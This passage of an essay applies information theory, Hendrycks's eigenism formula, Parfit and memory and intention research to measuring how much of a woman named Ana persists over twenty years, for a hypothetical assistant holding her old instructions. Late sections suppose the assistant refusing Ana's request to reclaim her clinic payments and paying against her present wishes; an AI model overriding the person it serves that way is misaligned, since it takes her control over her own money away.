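That figure describes the nurses as a group, so it is the same whether or not Ana changed her mind. To get a figure for her, one can divide the probability of her pair of answers by what it would be if answers at the two ages were unrelated, then take the base-2 logarithm. She scores 0.68 bits if she kept her answer and −1.32 if she changed it, and these scores average 0.28 across the group. Both scores depend on using nurses as the comparison group.

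Algorithmic information needs no comparison group. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x given y. *Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, 2026) uses these quantities to define what makes something the same individual over time in cellular automata, grids of cells that update by a fixed rule. If someone could write out Ana's mind at 30 as x and her mind at 50 as y, K(x|y) would be the fewest bits needed to reconstruct her mind at 30 from her mind at 50.

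However, no program can calculate K for every string. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a million bits. That short program would itself be a description of the string in fewer than a million bits, which contradicts the string's complexity. Compression software can only put an upper limit on K.

Both kinds of information also count a reversed belief as a preserved one. If every nurse who said yes at 30 said no at 50, and every nurse who said no said yes, the earlier answers would predict the later ones perfectly and the two would share the full 1 bit. A woman who had reversed all her convictions would score as high as one who had kept them. Doubrovinski wants a definition of individuality to give the same result however the states are encoded, which is reasonable for patterns on a grid. For Parfit, though, a belief connects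 two times only if the person still holds it. An assistant using shared information would also have to check that the content of the belief is the same.

### Hendrycks's formula

Hendrycks divides the information in a person's pattern among everyone who carries it, using a rule that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1951 for sharing the proceeds of cooperation. Imagine the carriers entering a room one at a time. Each newcomer gets credit for whatever information about the pattern they add to what the people already in the room have between them. The Shapley value is a carrier's average credit over every possible order of arrival. If u is the pattern and φᵢ(u) is carrier i's Shapley value, then the connectedness of i to u is

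cᵤ(i) = φᵢ(u) / H(u).

Suppose Ana's pattern today contains 100 bits. She alone carries 40 of them, she shares 30 with her husband, and millions of people carry the other 30, which include her knowledge of her language. Leaving out those last 30, if Ana is counted first, she contributes 70 bits and her husband adds none. If he is counted first, he contributes 30 and she adds 40. Averaged over the two orders, she contributes 55 bits and he contributes 15. The 30 bits that millions of people carry add almost nothing to either average, because all those people split the credit. Ana's score is therefore about 0.55.

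The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions: the shares add up to what the whole group has, interchangeable carriers get equal shares, a carrier who never adds anything gets zero, and a carrier's share of two separate pieces of information together is the sum of its shares of each. Hendrycks relies most on the first condition. The scores of everyone alive now sum to 1, so extra copies of a pattern cannot increase total connectedness. The total over future carriers is lower because some of the pattern will have disappeared.

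The full calculation gets long with many carriers, since twenty of them can form over a million different groups. A simpler method splits the credit for each piece of information equally among those who hold it. For Ana this gives 40 + 30/2 + almost nothing, or 55 again. The simpler method fails for information that exists only in combination. Suppose Ana remembers only that she and her sister voted differently in a strike ballot, and her sister remembers only her own vote. They can work out Ana's vote only by combining their memories. If each sister was equally likely to vote either way, the Shapley value gives each of them half a bit, while the simpler method gives them no credit because neither holds the information alone.

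In this example, Ana scores 0.55 with herself even though she has lost nothing. If an assistant that counts as a carrier copies her 40 private bits, she gets credit for only 20 of them and her score falls to about 0.35, although nothing in her has changed. If her husband dies, she gets full credit for the 30 bits they shared, and her score rises from 0.55 to 0.70.

Copying can also reverse the ranking of Ana's past selves. The assistant's archive begins when she is 30. Suppose she still has 30 of the 100 bits in her pattern at 20, none of them in the archive, and 50 of the 100 bits in her pattern at 40, all of them in the archive. If no other person holds any of these bits, she scores 0.30 with herself at 20 and 0.25 with herself at 40. The assistant would then give more weight to her self at 20, although she has kept more of her pattern from 40.

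Hendrycks counts only carriers that have wellbeing, because the theory uses connectedness to weight wellbeing. A diary therefore doesn't lower Ana's score. His estimates assume that an AI companion is sentient and give it a share, but if it isn't sentient, its share is zero. Ana therefore scores 0.35 if her assistant is sentient and 0.55 if it isn't, and nobody could find out which is true by studying Ana.

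### The published estimates

An appendix to *Eigenism* estimates how one representative person's pattern is spread across other people and animals. Hendrycks tried three models:

- The evidence-weighted model starts from the channels through which people come to carry parts of one another, such as conversations, household life and shared projects. It weights each channel by hours of exposure, discounts it for forgetting, and gives more credit to private or rare experiences than to generic ones. It then divides the result among the carriers with an approximate Shapley rule.
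- The latent layer model divides a person into layers, such as private memory, the history of a relationship and cultural background. Nobody knows how large each layer is, so the model sets limits, including a cap on generic layers and a ranking of some carriers, and takes a central point among the solutions that fit.
- The lifecycle attention model splits a typical life into phases and contexts, such as school, work and family, and divides the time in each among the people present.

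The main table comes from the first model. These are some of its figures:

| Carrier | Connectedness to the person |
|---|---|
| The person themselves | 0.577 |
| Spouse | 0.093 |
| Only child | 0.085 |
| Close AI companion, if sentient | 0.070 |
| Each parent | 0.026 |
| Best friend | 0.020 |
| Each colleague | 0.0026 |
| Each foreign stranger | 6.3 × 10⁻¹³ |

Hendrycks calls the estimates "illustrative rather than definitive". He describes the exposure hours and forgetting rates as informed guesses, and warns that the division into channels is coarse and that the model simply adds up parts of identity that may interact. The table's 0.577 is a person's share of their own present pattern, so it doesn't measure how much of Ana at 30 remains at 50, which is the assistant's question.

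*Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, an essay on the blog Bentham's Newsletter, objects that the numbers seem "a bit made up". It asks what happens to the spouse's figure if she has dementia, and why a baby should share a parent's psychology at all. If the reason is genetic, an adopted baby should score lower.

Under the formula, if dementia made Ana's husband forget their life together, he would no longer carry those 30 bits and his share would fall to almost nothing. But the model behind the table would still count the hours they had spent together, less a standard discount for forgetting. The reply about the baby has the same problem. The lifecycle attention model can treat an adopted child like any other because it counts time spent together, but a newborn who has spent weeks with a parent has not taken on the parent's memories or values. Both problems arise because the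 estimates measure opportunities to pass on information, while the formula measures how much information was passed on.

The essay also says that the theory makes you matter around 360 billion times more than a foreign stranger, but the figures in the table above give about 900 billion. The essay refers to a column heading that this table doesn't have, so it was probably written about an earlier version. If so, a revision more than doubled the ratio. A change that large would be unsurprising for informed guesses about such tiny quantities, but it is a reason not to base anyone's entitlements on them.

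The list of inputs is the part of the exercise that is useful to the assistant. The assistant could replace the guessed hours with records of actual conversations, and the guessed forgetting rate with tests of what Ana still remembers. This would give it evidence about particular connections without requiring a model of everyone else in her life.

### How connectedness fades and how it can return

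Hendrycks argues that connectedness falls over time because each step of transmission loses some information, so his theory needs no separate discount for the distant future. Behind this is a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let X be Ana at 30, Y be Ana at 40 and Z be Ana at 50. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

Ana at 50 can't have more information about Ana at 30 than Ana at 40 had. If 60 of the original 100 bits survived to age 40, at most 60 can survive to age 50.

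Y has to be everything in Ana's mind at 40, including memories she can't retrieve. A name she can't recall at 40 but recalls at 50 doesn't violate the inequality, because the name was already part of Y. Her measured connectedness can therefore rise from one test to the next even without outside help.

A diary breaks the condition because it is a side channel, carrying information from Ana at 30 to Ana at 50 without going through Ana at 40. Suppose her mind retains 45 of the original bits at 50, and reading her old diary gives her back 20 that she had lost by 40. She now has 65, more than the 60 she had at 40. The inequality still limits her to what her mind at 40 and the diary together contained. An old friend who retells a story is also a side channel, as is an assistant that shows her old photographs, which makes later tests of her memory harder to interpret.

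One can measure how much information came back this way. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) calls a system a sufficient predictor of its own future if its past adds nothing to what its present tells you about that future. Any shortfall is I(Z;X|Y), the information that Z has about X beyond what Y provides. In Ana's case this is the 20 bits from the diary. Krakauer and colleagues show that the shortfall is zero if the surroundings add nothing to the system's next state beyond what its present state predicts. So a positive figure means that something outside Ana stored information about her past and returned it to her.

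Those 20 bits count under Parfit's wide reading of the causal condition if the diary is reliable, but not under his narrow reading. An assistant could report both figures, 0.45 without those bits and 0.65 with them, if it kept a log of what it had shown her and when.

The inequality applies to mutual information but not to Shapley shares. Ana's share rose to 0.70 after her husband died, even though she had recovered nothing. An assistant that tracked her share could therefore wrongly conclude that she had become more like her former self.

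### Which information counts

*Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* presents a dilemma about which properties belong in the pattern. If every physical property counts, people have slightly more reason to care about someone with a similarly shaped oesophagus. Hendrycks anticipates this kind of objection and replies that common characteristics such as race make a negligible difference, but the essay argues that they should make none. If only psychological properties count, the essay argues that there is probably no principled way to specify which those are.

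For one person over time, the physical option is even worse than the essay suggests. Ana's genome differs from other people's at millions of places, and nearly all of those differences will still be there when she is 70. They would dominate the score, so she would score close to 1 with any later self, including one with advanced dementia.

The psychological option is more workable for an assistant than for a theory of morality. Parfit's kinds of connection can serve as the list. An accent or a phobia might be hard to place, but the assistant could calculate the score with and without the doubtful items to see whether the difference matters. A rule about old instructions can depend on a list drawn up for convenience if Ana agrees to the list in advance, but a supreme principle of morality should not.

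Even within psychology, bits do not measure importance. Suppose Ana remembers 1,000 episodes from her twenties, at 20 bits each, and holds 50 values that she could rate on a seven-point scale. The episodes come to 20,000 bits and the values to at most about 140. Memory therefore makes up over 99% of the total, whereas More ranked memory last and values first. Measuring everything in bits does provide the common unit that a weighted average needs, but it also weights memory and values by how long each takes to describe. The essay makes a related point, that it would be absurd to care more about one of two otherwise identical people because that one happens to share your favourite colour.

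Hendrycks recognises one version of this problem. Entropy is highest for pure noise, so random television static takes more bits to encode than a well-organised photograph. An AI with randomly scrambled internal settings might therefore appear to contain a lot of information. For Ana, noise would mostly distort the denominator. Suppose she has kept 60 of 100 meaningful bits from her thirties, for a score of 0.6. If the record of her thirties also contains 100 bits of typing errors and passing moods, none of which lasted, her score drops to 0.3.

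His repair is to replace entropy with effective complexity, a concept from the physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd. Effective complexity is the length of a concise description of something's regularities, leaving out whatever is random. Static has almost none, because "random dots" describes it completely. A photograph has more. The formula becomes

cᵤᴱ(i) = φᵢᴱ(u) / E(u),

where E(u) is the effective complexity of the pattern and φᵢᴱ(u) is carrier i's Shapley share of the effective complexity they have in common with it.

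Nobody can calculate this exactly, because effective complexity rests on algorithmic information, which no program can compute in general. Hendrycks gives no procedure for approximating it. One possible approach is to choose a family of statistical models, find the model that gives the shortest total description of Ana's records, and count only the length of the model, not the details it leaves unexplained. The result would depend on the family chosen. For example, models that look for monthly patterns would pick up her payments into the clinic fund, while models of her vocabulary would miss them.

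A deeper problem is that some of the most important connections are not regularities. Ana may have decided to become an organiser after one night on an understaffed ward. That night fits no pattern in her life, so a description of her regularities could discard it along with the typing errors. Buying the same brand of soap for thirty years is very regular but hardly matters. Effective complexity would remove much of the noise from an estimate of Ana's habits and temperament, but an assistant should not use it to decide which of her memories count.

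### What suits one person over time

The redundancy penalty is the part of the formula that fits Ana worst. Hendrycks designed it for cases such as an AI that makes a thousand identical copies of itself and then deletes 999. On his view, deleting them is closer to closing browser tabs than to killing a thousand people, because nothing unique disappears. *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* objects that each copy's weight approaches zero as the number of copies grows. If the universe is infinite and contains endless duplicates of everyone on Earth, nobody's interests would matter. The penalty also implies that creating a million more copies of someone being tortured adds nothing bad, because the copies only divide his weight between them.

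These are strong objections to a theory of whom to care about. The measurement problem arises even in a finite universe, since Ana's husband and her assistant are enough to cause it. The question about the clinic is how much of the young organiser is left in Ana, and the answer should not change because someone else also remembers the organiser.

Hendrycks says the penalty is not intrinsic to eigenism, so he can drop it and keep the theory. A simpler measure would then be I(X;Y)/H(X), where X is Ana at 30 and Y is Ana at 50. This gives the retained share, regardless of who else has a copy. Dividing by H(Y) instead gives the inherited share.

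Removing the penalty creates a problem, because the penalty also kept generic information from counting: Ana had to split the credit for knowing her language with millions of others. Without it, she would keep 30 of her 100 bits even if she lost everything distinctive about herself but could still speak. The remedy is to measure only what remains uncertain about Ana once you know what is true of nearly everyone around her. Doubrovinski does something similar by taking the rules of the cellular automaton as given, so that an individual gets no credit for what the rules supply. With this change, 70 of Ana's 100 bits would count. If she kept 28 of them, her score would be 0.4, and neither her assistant's archive nor her husband's memory could change it. This follows Parfit's suggestion that distinctive connections matter more, but someone still has to decide who "everyone around her" is.

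Krakauer and colleagues developed two related measures to find individuals in biological data, and they think the measures could apply to a "personality-type" as well as to a cell or an organism. The first, A\*, is the mutual information between a system's present state and its next one. The second, A, counts only what the present state adds to what the surroundings already predict. If Ana still believes in strong unions mainly because everyone she works with does, the belief counts toward A\* but adds little to A, because her workplace already predicts it. A\* seems better for a retrospective estimate, since Ana kept the belief even if her colleagues helped sustain it. A is more informative for a forecast about Ana as an executive abroad, because she would be leaving those colleagues behind. Both measures depend on which variables one records and over what interval, and Krakauer and colleagues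 warn that very short or very long intervals are unlikely to show any regularities.

Other formulas measure continuity instead of connectedness. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) defines an AI agent's continuity at each step as 1 minus the distance between its current and previous states, and averages this over time. If Ana moved a distance of 0.05 every year for twenty years, her average continuity would be 0.95, even if every step went in the same direction and she ended up with nothing in common with her younger self. The paper adds a test that compares the current state with a fixed reference state and gives 1 if the two are close enough and 0 if they aren't. This is closer to a measure of connectedness, but it doesn't capture how connected the two states are beyond whether they pass the threshold.

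Doubrovinski likewise scores a chain of states by its largest single step, so a long series of small changes can replace everything and still score low. His treatment of exact copies is more useful for Ana's case. Two copies contain the same information, so no measurement of their contents can tell them apart, but changing one affects only that copy's future. By this test, an archived copy of Ana is a separate line of descent from the moment the assistant makes it, and it takes nothing away from her.

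The same test separates a conviction that Ana has kept from one that she lost and later formed again for unrelated reasons. If she had not held it at 30, would she hold it now? In a cellular automaton, a researcher can change the earlier state and rerun the rule to find out. Nobody can do that with Ana, so the assistant would have to look in her records for evidence of how she came to hold the conviction and whether she ever stopped holding it.

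## Memories and carried-out intentions as evidence

The assistant can check Ana's memories and plans against her records more directly than it can check her other connections, because an old diary entry or message shows what happened and what she meant to do next. It can ask her at 50 about an evening she described at 30, or look up whether she did what she had planned. But her memory may match the record only because she has seen the record since, and her action may match the plan without having resulted from it.

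### Testing memory against a record

To measure retention, a researcher needs a list of events recorded when they happened and a rule for deciding whether the person still remembers each one. The retained share is the number of events remembered divided by the number tested.

Several psychologists have made such lists from their own lives, and *Replicating autobiographical memory research using social media* (Talarico, 2021) reviews their results. Marigold Linton recorded two events a day for six years and tested herself on them repeatedly, mainly to see whether she could date them. She forgot less than 1% of events within the first year and just under a third by the end. Willem Wagenaar recorded one event a day for six years, noting who was there, what happened, where and when, plus one critical detail to check his recall against. He tested himself on each event only once. After six years,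 he could not remember about 40% of events even when he read the full description. Richard White, who used a similar method, had forgotten about 40% after six months.

Each of these figures comes from one person, and the tests differed. Linton's repeated tests gave her practice that Wagenaar did not get, which may partly explain her better score. She also recorded fewer routine events, such as regular tennis games with the same partners. An assistant that logged every phone call and bus journey would find that she forgot much more. The act of recording seems to matter less. When Charles Thompson had students record events from their roommates' lives, the students and the roommates remembered the events equally well.

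The closest match to Ana's case is *If My Memory Serves Me Well* (Storms, 2024), in which a Belgian psychologist tested his memory of 2,542 events from 24 years of his own diary. He had written the entries with no plan to study them and had never reread them. He remembered 63.9% of the events. Because it was often unclear whether a vague impression counted, he also rated how well he remembered each event from 1 to 7. The events he had marked as remembered averaged only 4.51. To give partial memories partial credit, one can rescale his ratings so that 1 becomes 0 and 7 becomes 1. His average over all events is then 0.39, compared with 0.64 when each event counts as either remembered or not.

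None of these diarists could fully check what they remembered against what had happened, since the diary was their only record. Diamond, Armson and Levine (2020), in *The Truth Is Out There*, solved this by using two events whose every step they knew. One was a 30-minute audio-guided tour of artworks and other objects at a Toronto hospital, which participants described two days later. The other was a scripted procedure for fitting a respirator mask, which hospital employees described, in most cases months or years after going through it. The researchers split each account into separate details, and between 93% and 95% of those they could check were right. This share did not fall with age or delay, though the number of details did. Even at best, people recalled only about a quarter of the experience, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Memories of Past Events Retain Remarkable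 Fidelity as We Age*.

Accuracy and retention are therefore separate quantities, and connectedness depends mostly on retention. Suppose an evening in Ana's past had 200 checkable details and she recalls 50 of them. If 94% of those are right, her errors lower the retained share only from 0.25 to 0.235, while forgetting removes 0.75. *The Surprising Accuracy of Memory* (Neuroskeptic, 2020) reports that a panel of memory specialists had expected much more error, with a median guess that 40% of recalled details would be accurate. But the tour and the mask fitting were unusual events, and memories of an ordinary ward shift, which resembles many others, may be more prone to mix-ups.

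### Recall, cues and recognition

How much Ana appears to remember also depends on how much help she gets. In free recall, she would describe a period of her life with no prompts. In cued recall, the assistant would give her part of an event and ask for the rest. In recognition, she would only have to say whether something is familiar.

These methods can give very different totals. Ulric Neisser's encyclopedia entry *Natural Settings, Memory in* describes how Harry Bahrick and colleagues found that people could still recognise their classmates' yearbook photographs 35 years after leaving school, although their recall of the names had declined steadily. Wagenaar and White both remembered many more events as they gave themselves more of each event's description. Wagenaar also recovered some events he had given up on after someone who had been there told him more about them.

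The kind of cue matters too. Talarico tested herself with Timehop, an app that shows people what they posted or photographed on the same date in earlier years. She remembered 22 of the 24 events that the app showed only in images, but 21 of the 69 that it showed only in text. Some of this gap may reflect the age of the events, because her phone's photo archive went back only about three years while her posts went back further. She had forgotten 3 of 26 events from the previous year and 19 of 22 from five years before.

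In *Adults’ Memories of Long-past Events*, Lindsay and Read (2020) asked 36 people in Wales and Canada to reread eight entries each from diaries they had written 7 to 60 years earlier. On average, about three of the eight entries brought back something the person felt they had long forgotten, including one woman's serious romance at 17. Another two or three described a seemingly memorable event that the person did not remember at all. A free recall test, which gives no cues, would probably have scored both groups of events as forgotten and so missed the memories that rereading brought back.

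Parfit's definition supports giving people cues, because a memory connection holds if someone *can* now remember an earlier experience, whether or not it comes to mind unprompted. The woman who had forgotten her romance until she opened the diary could remember it all along, given the right cue. But every cue reveals something about the event, and a full diary entry reveals nearly everything. The assistant therefore has to give Ana enough to recall the event while withholding some detail that she could supply only from memory.

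### A probe test

A probe test checks recall with a random sample of logged events. Before the assistant looks at how memorable any event was, it draws 50 from the year Ana was 30. For each one, it gives a short cue, such as "the night the ward flooded", and withholds at least one detail it can check, such as who came to help. It counts the event as recalled only if she supplies such a detail. Storms similarly masked the names in his diary. His average memory rating was 5.26 out of 7 for entries where he correctly filled in both a person and a place, against 2.66 for entries where he filled in neither.

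If Ana recalls 12 of the 50 events, her retained share is 12/50 = 0.24. Another sample of 50 would probably have given a slightly different figure. With p = 0.24, n = 50 and z = 1.96, a standard formula for the 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

which gives about 0.14 to 0.37. The assistant can say that Ana remembers somewhere between a seventh and three eighths of the events in its log, but little more. If it tested 200 events and she recalled 48, the estimate would still be 0.24 and the interval would narrow to about 0.19 to 0.30. That would take many evenings. Storms found the work unexpectedly exhausting and managed at most 20 entries a day.

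The assistant can then ask easier questions about the same events. Suppose Ana recalls 20 of the 50, or 0.40, when it tells her who was at each event and where it happened. It then shows her two accounts of each event, one true and one altered, and she picks the true one 38 times. Some of these answers would be right by luck. If she knows k of the events and guesses the rest, she should be right k + (50 − k)/2 times, so 38 correct answers imply that she knows 26, or 0.52. Her retained share is 0.24, 0.40 or 0.52, depending on how much help she had.

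The interval of 0.14 to 0.37 accounts only for chance in which events were sampled, not for the choice of cue, the strictness of the scoring or the events that never entered the log. To compare Ana's memory of two periods, the assistant has to keep all three the same for both. It should also use each event only once, because testing her on an event reminds her of it.

### Memories revised to fit the present

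People also fill gaps in memory with what they think must have happened. Lindsay and Read asked adults whether they had seen cigarette advertisements on television as young children. Canadian and American television stopped showing them in 1971, yet more than half of the respondents born later said they had seen one, and about a third said they remembered it. They could probably picture one because they had seen films, magazine advertisements and other commercials.

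According to Michael Ross's theory, which Neisser summarises, people remember their own earlier characteristics by starting from what they are like now and adjusting for the change they would expect. If they think a trait is stable, they remember the past as resembling the present. If they think something should have changed them, they remember a bigger difference than there was. In a 1984 experiment by Michael Conway and Ross, students who had taken a study-skills course remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time. Students still on the waiting list showed no such bias.

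Ana could make either mistake. If she thinks of her move into management as a break with her past, she may remember the young organiser as more radical than she was. If she thinks she has always been moderate, she may forget views she once held strongly. One of Lindsay and Read's participants found from an old diary that they had been a monarchist at 14 and wrote, "I thought I never was." Another had forgotten holding the strong anti-abortion views in her diary. The assistant should therefore rely on what Ana wrote at 30 to judge what she believed then, and treat her present account as evidence of how she sees the past now.

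Asking her how sure she is will not settle the matter. Neisser notes that eyewitnesses may be completely wrong even when they feel certain. Confidence is somewhat informative in calmer conditions. Storms rated his certainty about each date he guessed, and his errors tended to be smaller when he was more certain, with a correlation of −0.44. But this correlation accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in his errors, which averaged a year and a half.

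What the person can describe is a better sign that a memory is true. According to *Memory justifications provide valid indicators of retrieval accuracy across time*, true and false memories have much in common, but people usually recollect more of the past when the memory is true. The high accuracy that Diamond and colleagues found also came from letting people describe events in their own words. Diamond writes in TheScienceBreaker's *How accurate is our memory?* that the result applies to recall without misleading information or leading questions. Even then, 76% of participants made at least one error. The result doesn't apply when an assistant asks a leading question such as "Do you remember how angry you were at the strike meeting?"

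### Memories that the assistant supplied

Parfit gives three conditions for really remembering an experience: the person seems to remember it, they did have it, and the apparent memory depends on the experience in the normal way. A probe test checks the first condition and the log checks the second. Parfit describes a climber who lost consciousness and now seems to recall a shout that his companion later told him about. The climber meets the first two conditions but not the third. He would answer a probe about the shout correctly, and the test would count a memory connection that does not exist.

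The assistant could keep such cases out of Ana's results by logging its reminders and not testing her on those events, but the log would not include conversations that the reminders prompt. On seven occasions, a Timehop reminder led Talarico to contact someone who had shared the event and reminisce with them about it. If Ana does the same, her friend may tell her things that were not in the reminder.

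A more reliable method is to choose some records at random at the start and never use them for reminders. Suppose that, twenty years later, Ana recalls 24% of the events in this reserved set and 50% of comparable events that the assistant has shown her. The 24% is an estimate of what she would have remembered without reminders of those events, and the 26-percentage-point difference is the effect of the reminders. The drawback is that she gets no reminders of the reserved events, some of which she might have enjoyed. If she looks for one of these events herself, the assistant should show it to her and drop it from the set.

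Some of those 26 points are real connections, because talking and thinking about an event also helps preserve a person's own memory of it. How often Storms had talked or thought about an event was the best predictor of how well he remembered it, and accounted for over a quarter of the variation. Ana's photographs may have preserved her real memory of some evenings by prompting her to relive them, but for others she may have only the caption.

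The assistant can distinguish these cases by asking about something the reminder left out. Suppose it has often shown her a photograph captioned "Clinic opening, with Rosa", but has never shown her a diary entry about the power failing during the speeches. If she brings up the power cut, at least part of her memory probably comes from the evening itself, unless Rosa has mentioned it since. If she can say only that she was there with Rosa, she could have learned that from the caption. The assistant should then mark the connection as unknown, because many real memories of an evening twenty years ago are no more detailed than that.

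### Still intending and acting

For Parfit, an intention connects a person at the time they form it to themselves at the time they carry it out. If Ana decided at 30 to learn to drive and passed her test at 31, that links her at 30 to herself at 31, but not to herself at 50. Most intentions concern the next few days or months. The few that can connect selves twenty years apart are plans with a distant date, like the gift to the clinic, and plans with no end, like never crossing a picket line.

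For each intention, the assistant has to find out whether Ana still holds it, whether she has done what she intended, and whether she did it because of that intention. She may still intend to visit her aunt in Chile but never have gone, or she may have gone only because she had a conference there.

Psychologists have mostly studied how well people's intentions predict what they do. Paschal Sheeran's 2002 review combined ten earlier meta-analyses, covering 422 studies, and found an average correlation of 0.53 between what people intended and what they later did. Intentions therefore accounted for about 28% of the variation in behaviour. In a group of health studies, a median of 47% of people who intended to do something did not do it, while 7% of those who did not intend to do it did it anyway.

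These figures make action much stronger evidence than inaction. Suppose Ana behaves like the people in those studies, and the assistant starts with even odds that she still holds an intention. If she acts, the probability that she holds it rises to 0.53/(0.53 + 0.07), or about 88%. If she does not act, it falls to 0.47/(0.47 + 0.93), or about 34%, so an assistant that treated every unfulfilled plan as a lost connection would often be wrong. Inaction may be stronger evidence than the 47% implies, though, because researchers measured the intentions beforehand and some people had presumably changed their minds by the time they failed to act.

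People often intend to do what they already do habitually, so a correlation between intention and behaviour does not show that the intention caused the act. Webb and Sheeran (2006) therefore combined 47 experiments in which researchers had changed people's intentions and then measured their behaviour. On average, the interventions strengthened intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.36. So intentions influence behaviour, but a fairly large change in intention produces a smaller change in behaviour. These are averages across groups, so the assistant cannot use them to determine whether Ana's intention led to a particular act.

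Most of this research follows people for weeks or months, and goals can fade quickly after that. In the late 1980s, John Norcross and Dominic Vangarelli followed 200 people who had made New Year's resolutions. After a week, 77% said they were keeping them, and after two years 19% did. Resolutions are often attempts to break a habit, so they may fail more often than a plan to have children or pay off a house. A rate from a two-year study can't simply be extrapolated to twenty years, because plans that survive the first two years are probably more durable.

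### Coincidence and coercion

More's cases in chapter 3 of *The Diachronic Self* show why a matching action is not enough. Sarah intends to read the complete works of Aristotle, fails to start for months and gives up. The next year Brian, who has never heard of her, picks up the *Poetics* and goes on to read all of Aristotle. His reading matches her intention only by accident.

In the other version, an Aristotle fanatic called Dr. Megalos learns that Sarah has given up. He imprisons her and threatens to kill her unless she reads the works. This time Sarah does the reading herself, and her original intention is one of the causes, since Megalos would not have imprisoned her without it. Even so, More denies that there is a connection, because Sarah reads to stay alive and no longer has the wish that first drew her to Aristotle. He argues that an intention connects two times only if it leads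 to the act through the person's own psychology.

Coincidence can also happen within one life. If Sarah gave up her plan to read Aristotle and took a job ten years later that required her to read him, her records would show an intention, a long gap and then the reading. So would the records of a woman who had meant to read him all along and eventually found the time. To tell the two cases apart, the assistant would need evidence from the gap, such as a message in which Sarah says she has given up or a half-read copy of the *Ethics* that she took on every holiday.

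Coercion can also be milder. Ana might keep attending union meetings for years after losing interest because her friends would be hurt if she stopped. Her original commitment explains how she made those friends, much as Sarah's intention explains why Megalos chose her, but it no longer motivates her to go. By More's standard, her attendance in those years does not connect her to the commitment she made at 30.

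### When the assistant carries out the plan

An assistant that acts for Ana can carry out her intentions without her thinking about them again. By the time she is 50, it has made 240 monthly payments into the clinic fund because of a decision she made at 30. The software would have made the same payments on the same dates even if she had forgotten the clinic, turned against it or fallen into a coma.

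These payments therefore provide almost no evidence about Ana. In the calculation above, an act raised the odds because people who lack an intention rarely act on it. If the payment goes out whether or not she still wants it to, the assistant's estimate stays at its initial 50%. Someone who accepts Parfit's wide reading, on which any reliable cause will do, might reply that her intention reliably causes the payment through the assistant. But then a woman in a coma would stay just as connected to her earlier plans while her bank account could cover the payments.

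Ana's case becomes more like Dr. Megalos's once she asks for her money back. If the assistant refuses, as she told it to at 30, and pays the clinic when she turns 60, it will have carried out the plan against her wishes at the time. The cases are very different morally, because Ana asked for this and Sarah did not ask Megalos for anything. That difference matters to whether the assistant may refuse, but it doesn't make the payment evidence that Ana at 60 is carrying out an intention of her own.

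Delegating a plan need not end the connection, since people often delegate what they care about most so that they cannot forget it. One way to tell whether the connection has lasted is to look at interruptions. If Ana's bank card expired in the eighth year and she entered the new number the same evening, she was still acting on the plan. If the payments stopped for six months and she did not notice, she had probably forgotten the plan, though she might still have endorsed it if asked. The assistant could also require her to renew the instruction every few years and let it lapse unless she replies, so that each renewal is her own act.

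Asking Ana to renew a plan also reminds her of it, but reminders distort this test less than they distort memory tests. Telling her about an evening can give her everything she needs to pass a memory test on it, whereas telling her that she once planned to fund a clinic doesn't make her want to fund it. Similarly, More says that remembering an earlier person's intentions would not by itself lead him to adopt them, because his present personality would filter them. If Ana renews the plan after the reminder, some motive she has now supports it. That motive might only be a wish to avoid an awkward conversation, so the assistant should make it as easy to say no as to say yes.

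### What the records can establish

For plans that Ana carries out herself, the assistant has to piece together her intention, her action and her reasons from different records.

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar entry | Someone scheduled a visit to the clinic | Whether Ana went, or made the entry herself |
| Train ticket and phone location | Her phone travelled there that day | Why she went |
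| Purchase | Money left her account | Who chose the item, if others use the account |
| Message to a friend | She said that she still planned to help the clinic | Whether she was being polite |
| Diary entry written before the act | The reason she gave at the time | Whether another reason would have been enough |

Several records together are better evidence than any one of them. If Ana writes in March that she wants to volunteer because of what she saw as a young nurse, books the time off in April and goes in May, the order of events supports a link between the earlier intention and the act. An explanation she gives in June is weaker evidence, since by then she may be making sense of what she did. The lack of a record is only weak evidence that she had no such intention, because people rarely write down intentions they take for granted.

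### Plans dropped for good reason

Some plans end without any change in the person. Suppose that at 30 Ana had 20 plans that extended to age 50. At 50 she is acting on 5 of them because of her original intention, and doing what she planned in 3 others for unrelated reasons. She still holds 2 that she has not started. Events ended 4, such as a plan to care for someone who has since died, and she gave up the other 6.

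A simple count of matching actions gives 8/20 = 0.40. If the assistant removes the 3 coincidences and adds the 2 plans Ana still holds, it gets 7/20 = 0.35. If it also leaves the 4 plans that events ended out of the total, it gets 7/16, or about 0.44. On Parfit's definition, 0.35 is the right figure, because those 4 plans no longer connect anything. But 0.44 is better for deciding how much Ana has changed, since the death of someone she meant to look after is no evidence of whether she would have kept her word.

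The 6 plans that Ana gave up should also be sorted by why she gave them up. More traces an intention to a desire for some outcome and a belief that the action will bring it about, so a plan can end because either changes. If Ana stopped saving for the clinic because she came to believe that a campaign for public funding would treat more patients, she lost the intention but kept the desire. The assistant should score the intention as gone and count the desire only under her values.

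If Ana stopped because she no longer thinks strangers' medical bills are her concern, the desire has gone too. She may have changed her mind after careful thought, but good reasons for the change affect only how much weight the old wish should get. They do not restore the connection. So when Ana asks for her money back, the assistant needs to know whether she has stopped caring about patients who cannot pay or has found a better way to help them, which the payment records do not show.

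## Values, beliefs and personality traits as evidence

No diary entry can settle whether Ana still holds a value, such as caring about patients who cannot pay, the way an entry can settle what happened the night a ward flooded. The usual evidence is a person's answers to the same questions at different ages. Psychologists and sociologists have collected such answers, sometimes fifty years apart, from hundreds of thousands of people. Most of their results describe groups, though, and a figure for a group can differ greatly from the figure for an individual member.

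### Four meanings of stability

Suppose three nurses aged 30 score 40, 50 and 60 out of 100 for conscientiousness, the tendency to be organised and dependable. At 50 they score 60, 70 and 80. Their rank-order stability is perfect because each has kept her place relative to the others, and the correlation between the two sets of scores is 1. But their average score has risen by 20 points, and each nurse's absolute change is also 20 points.

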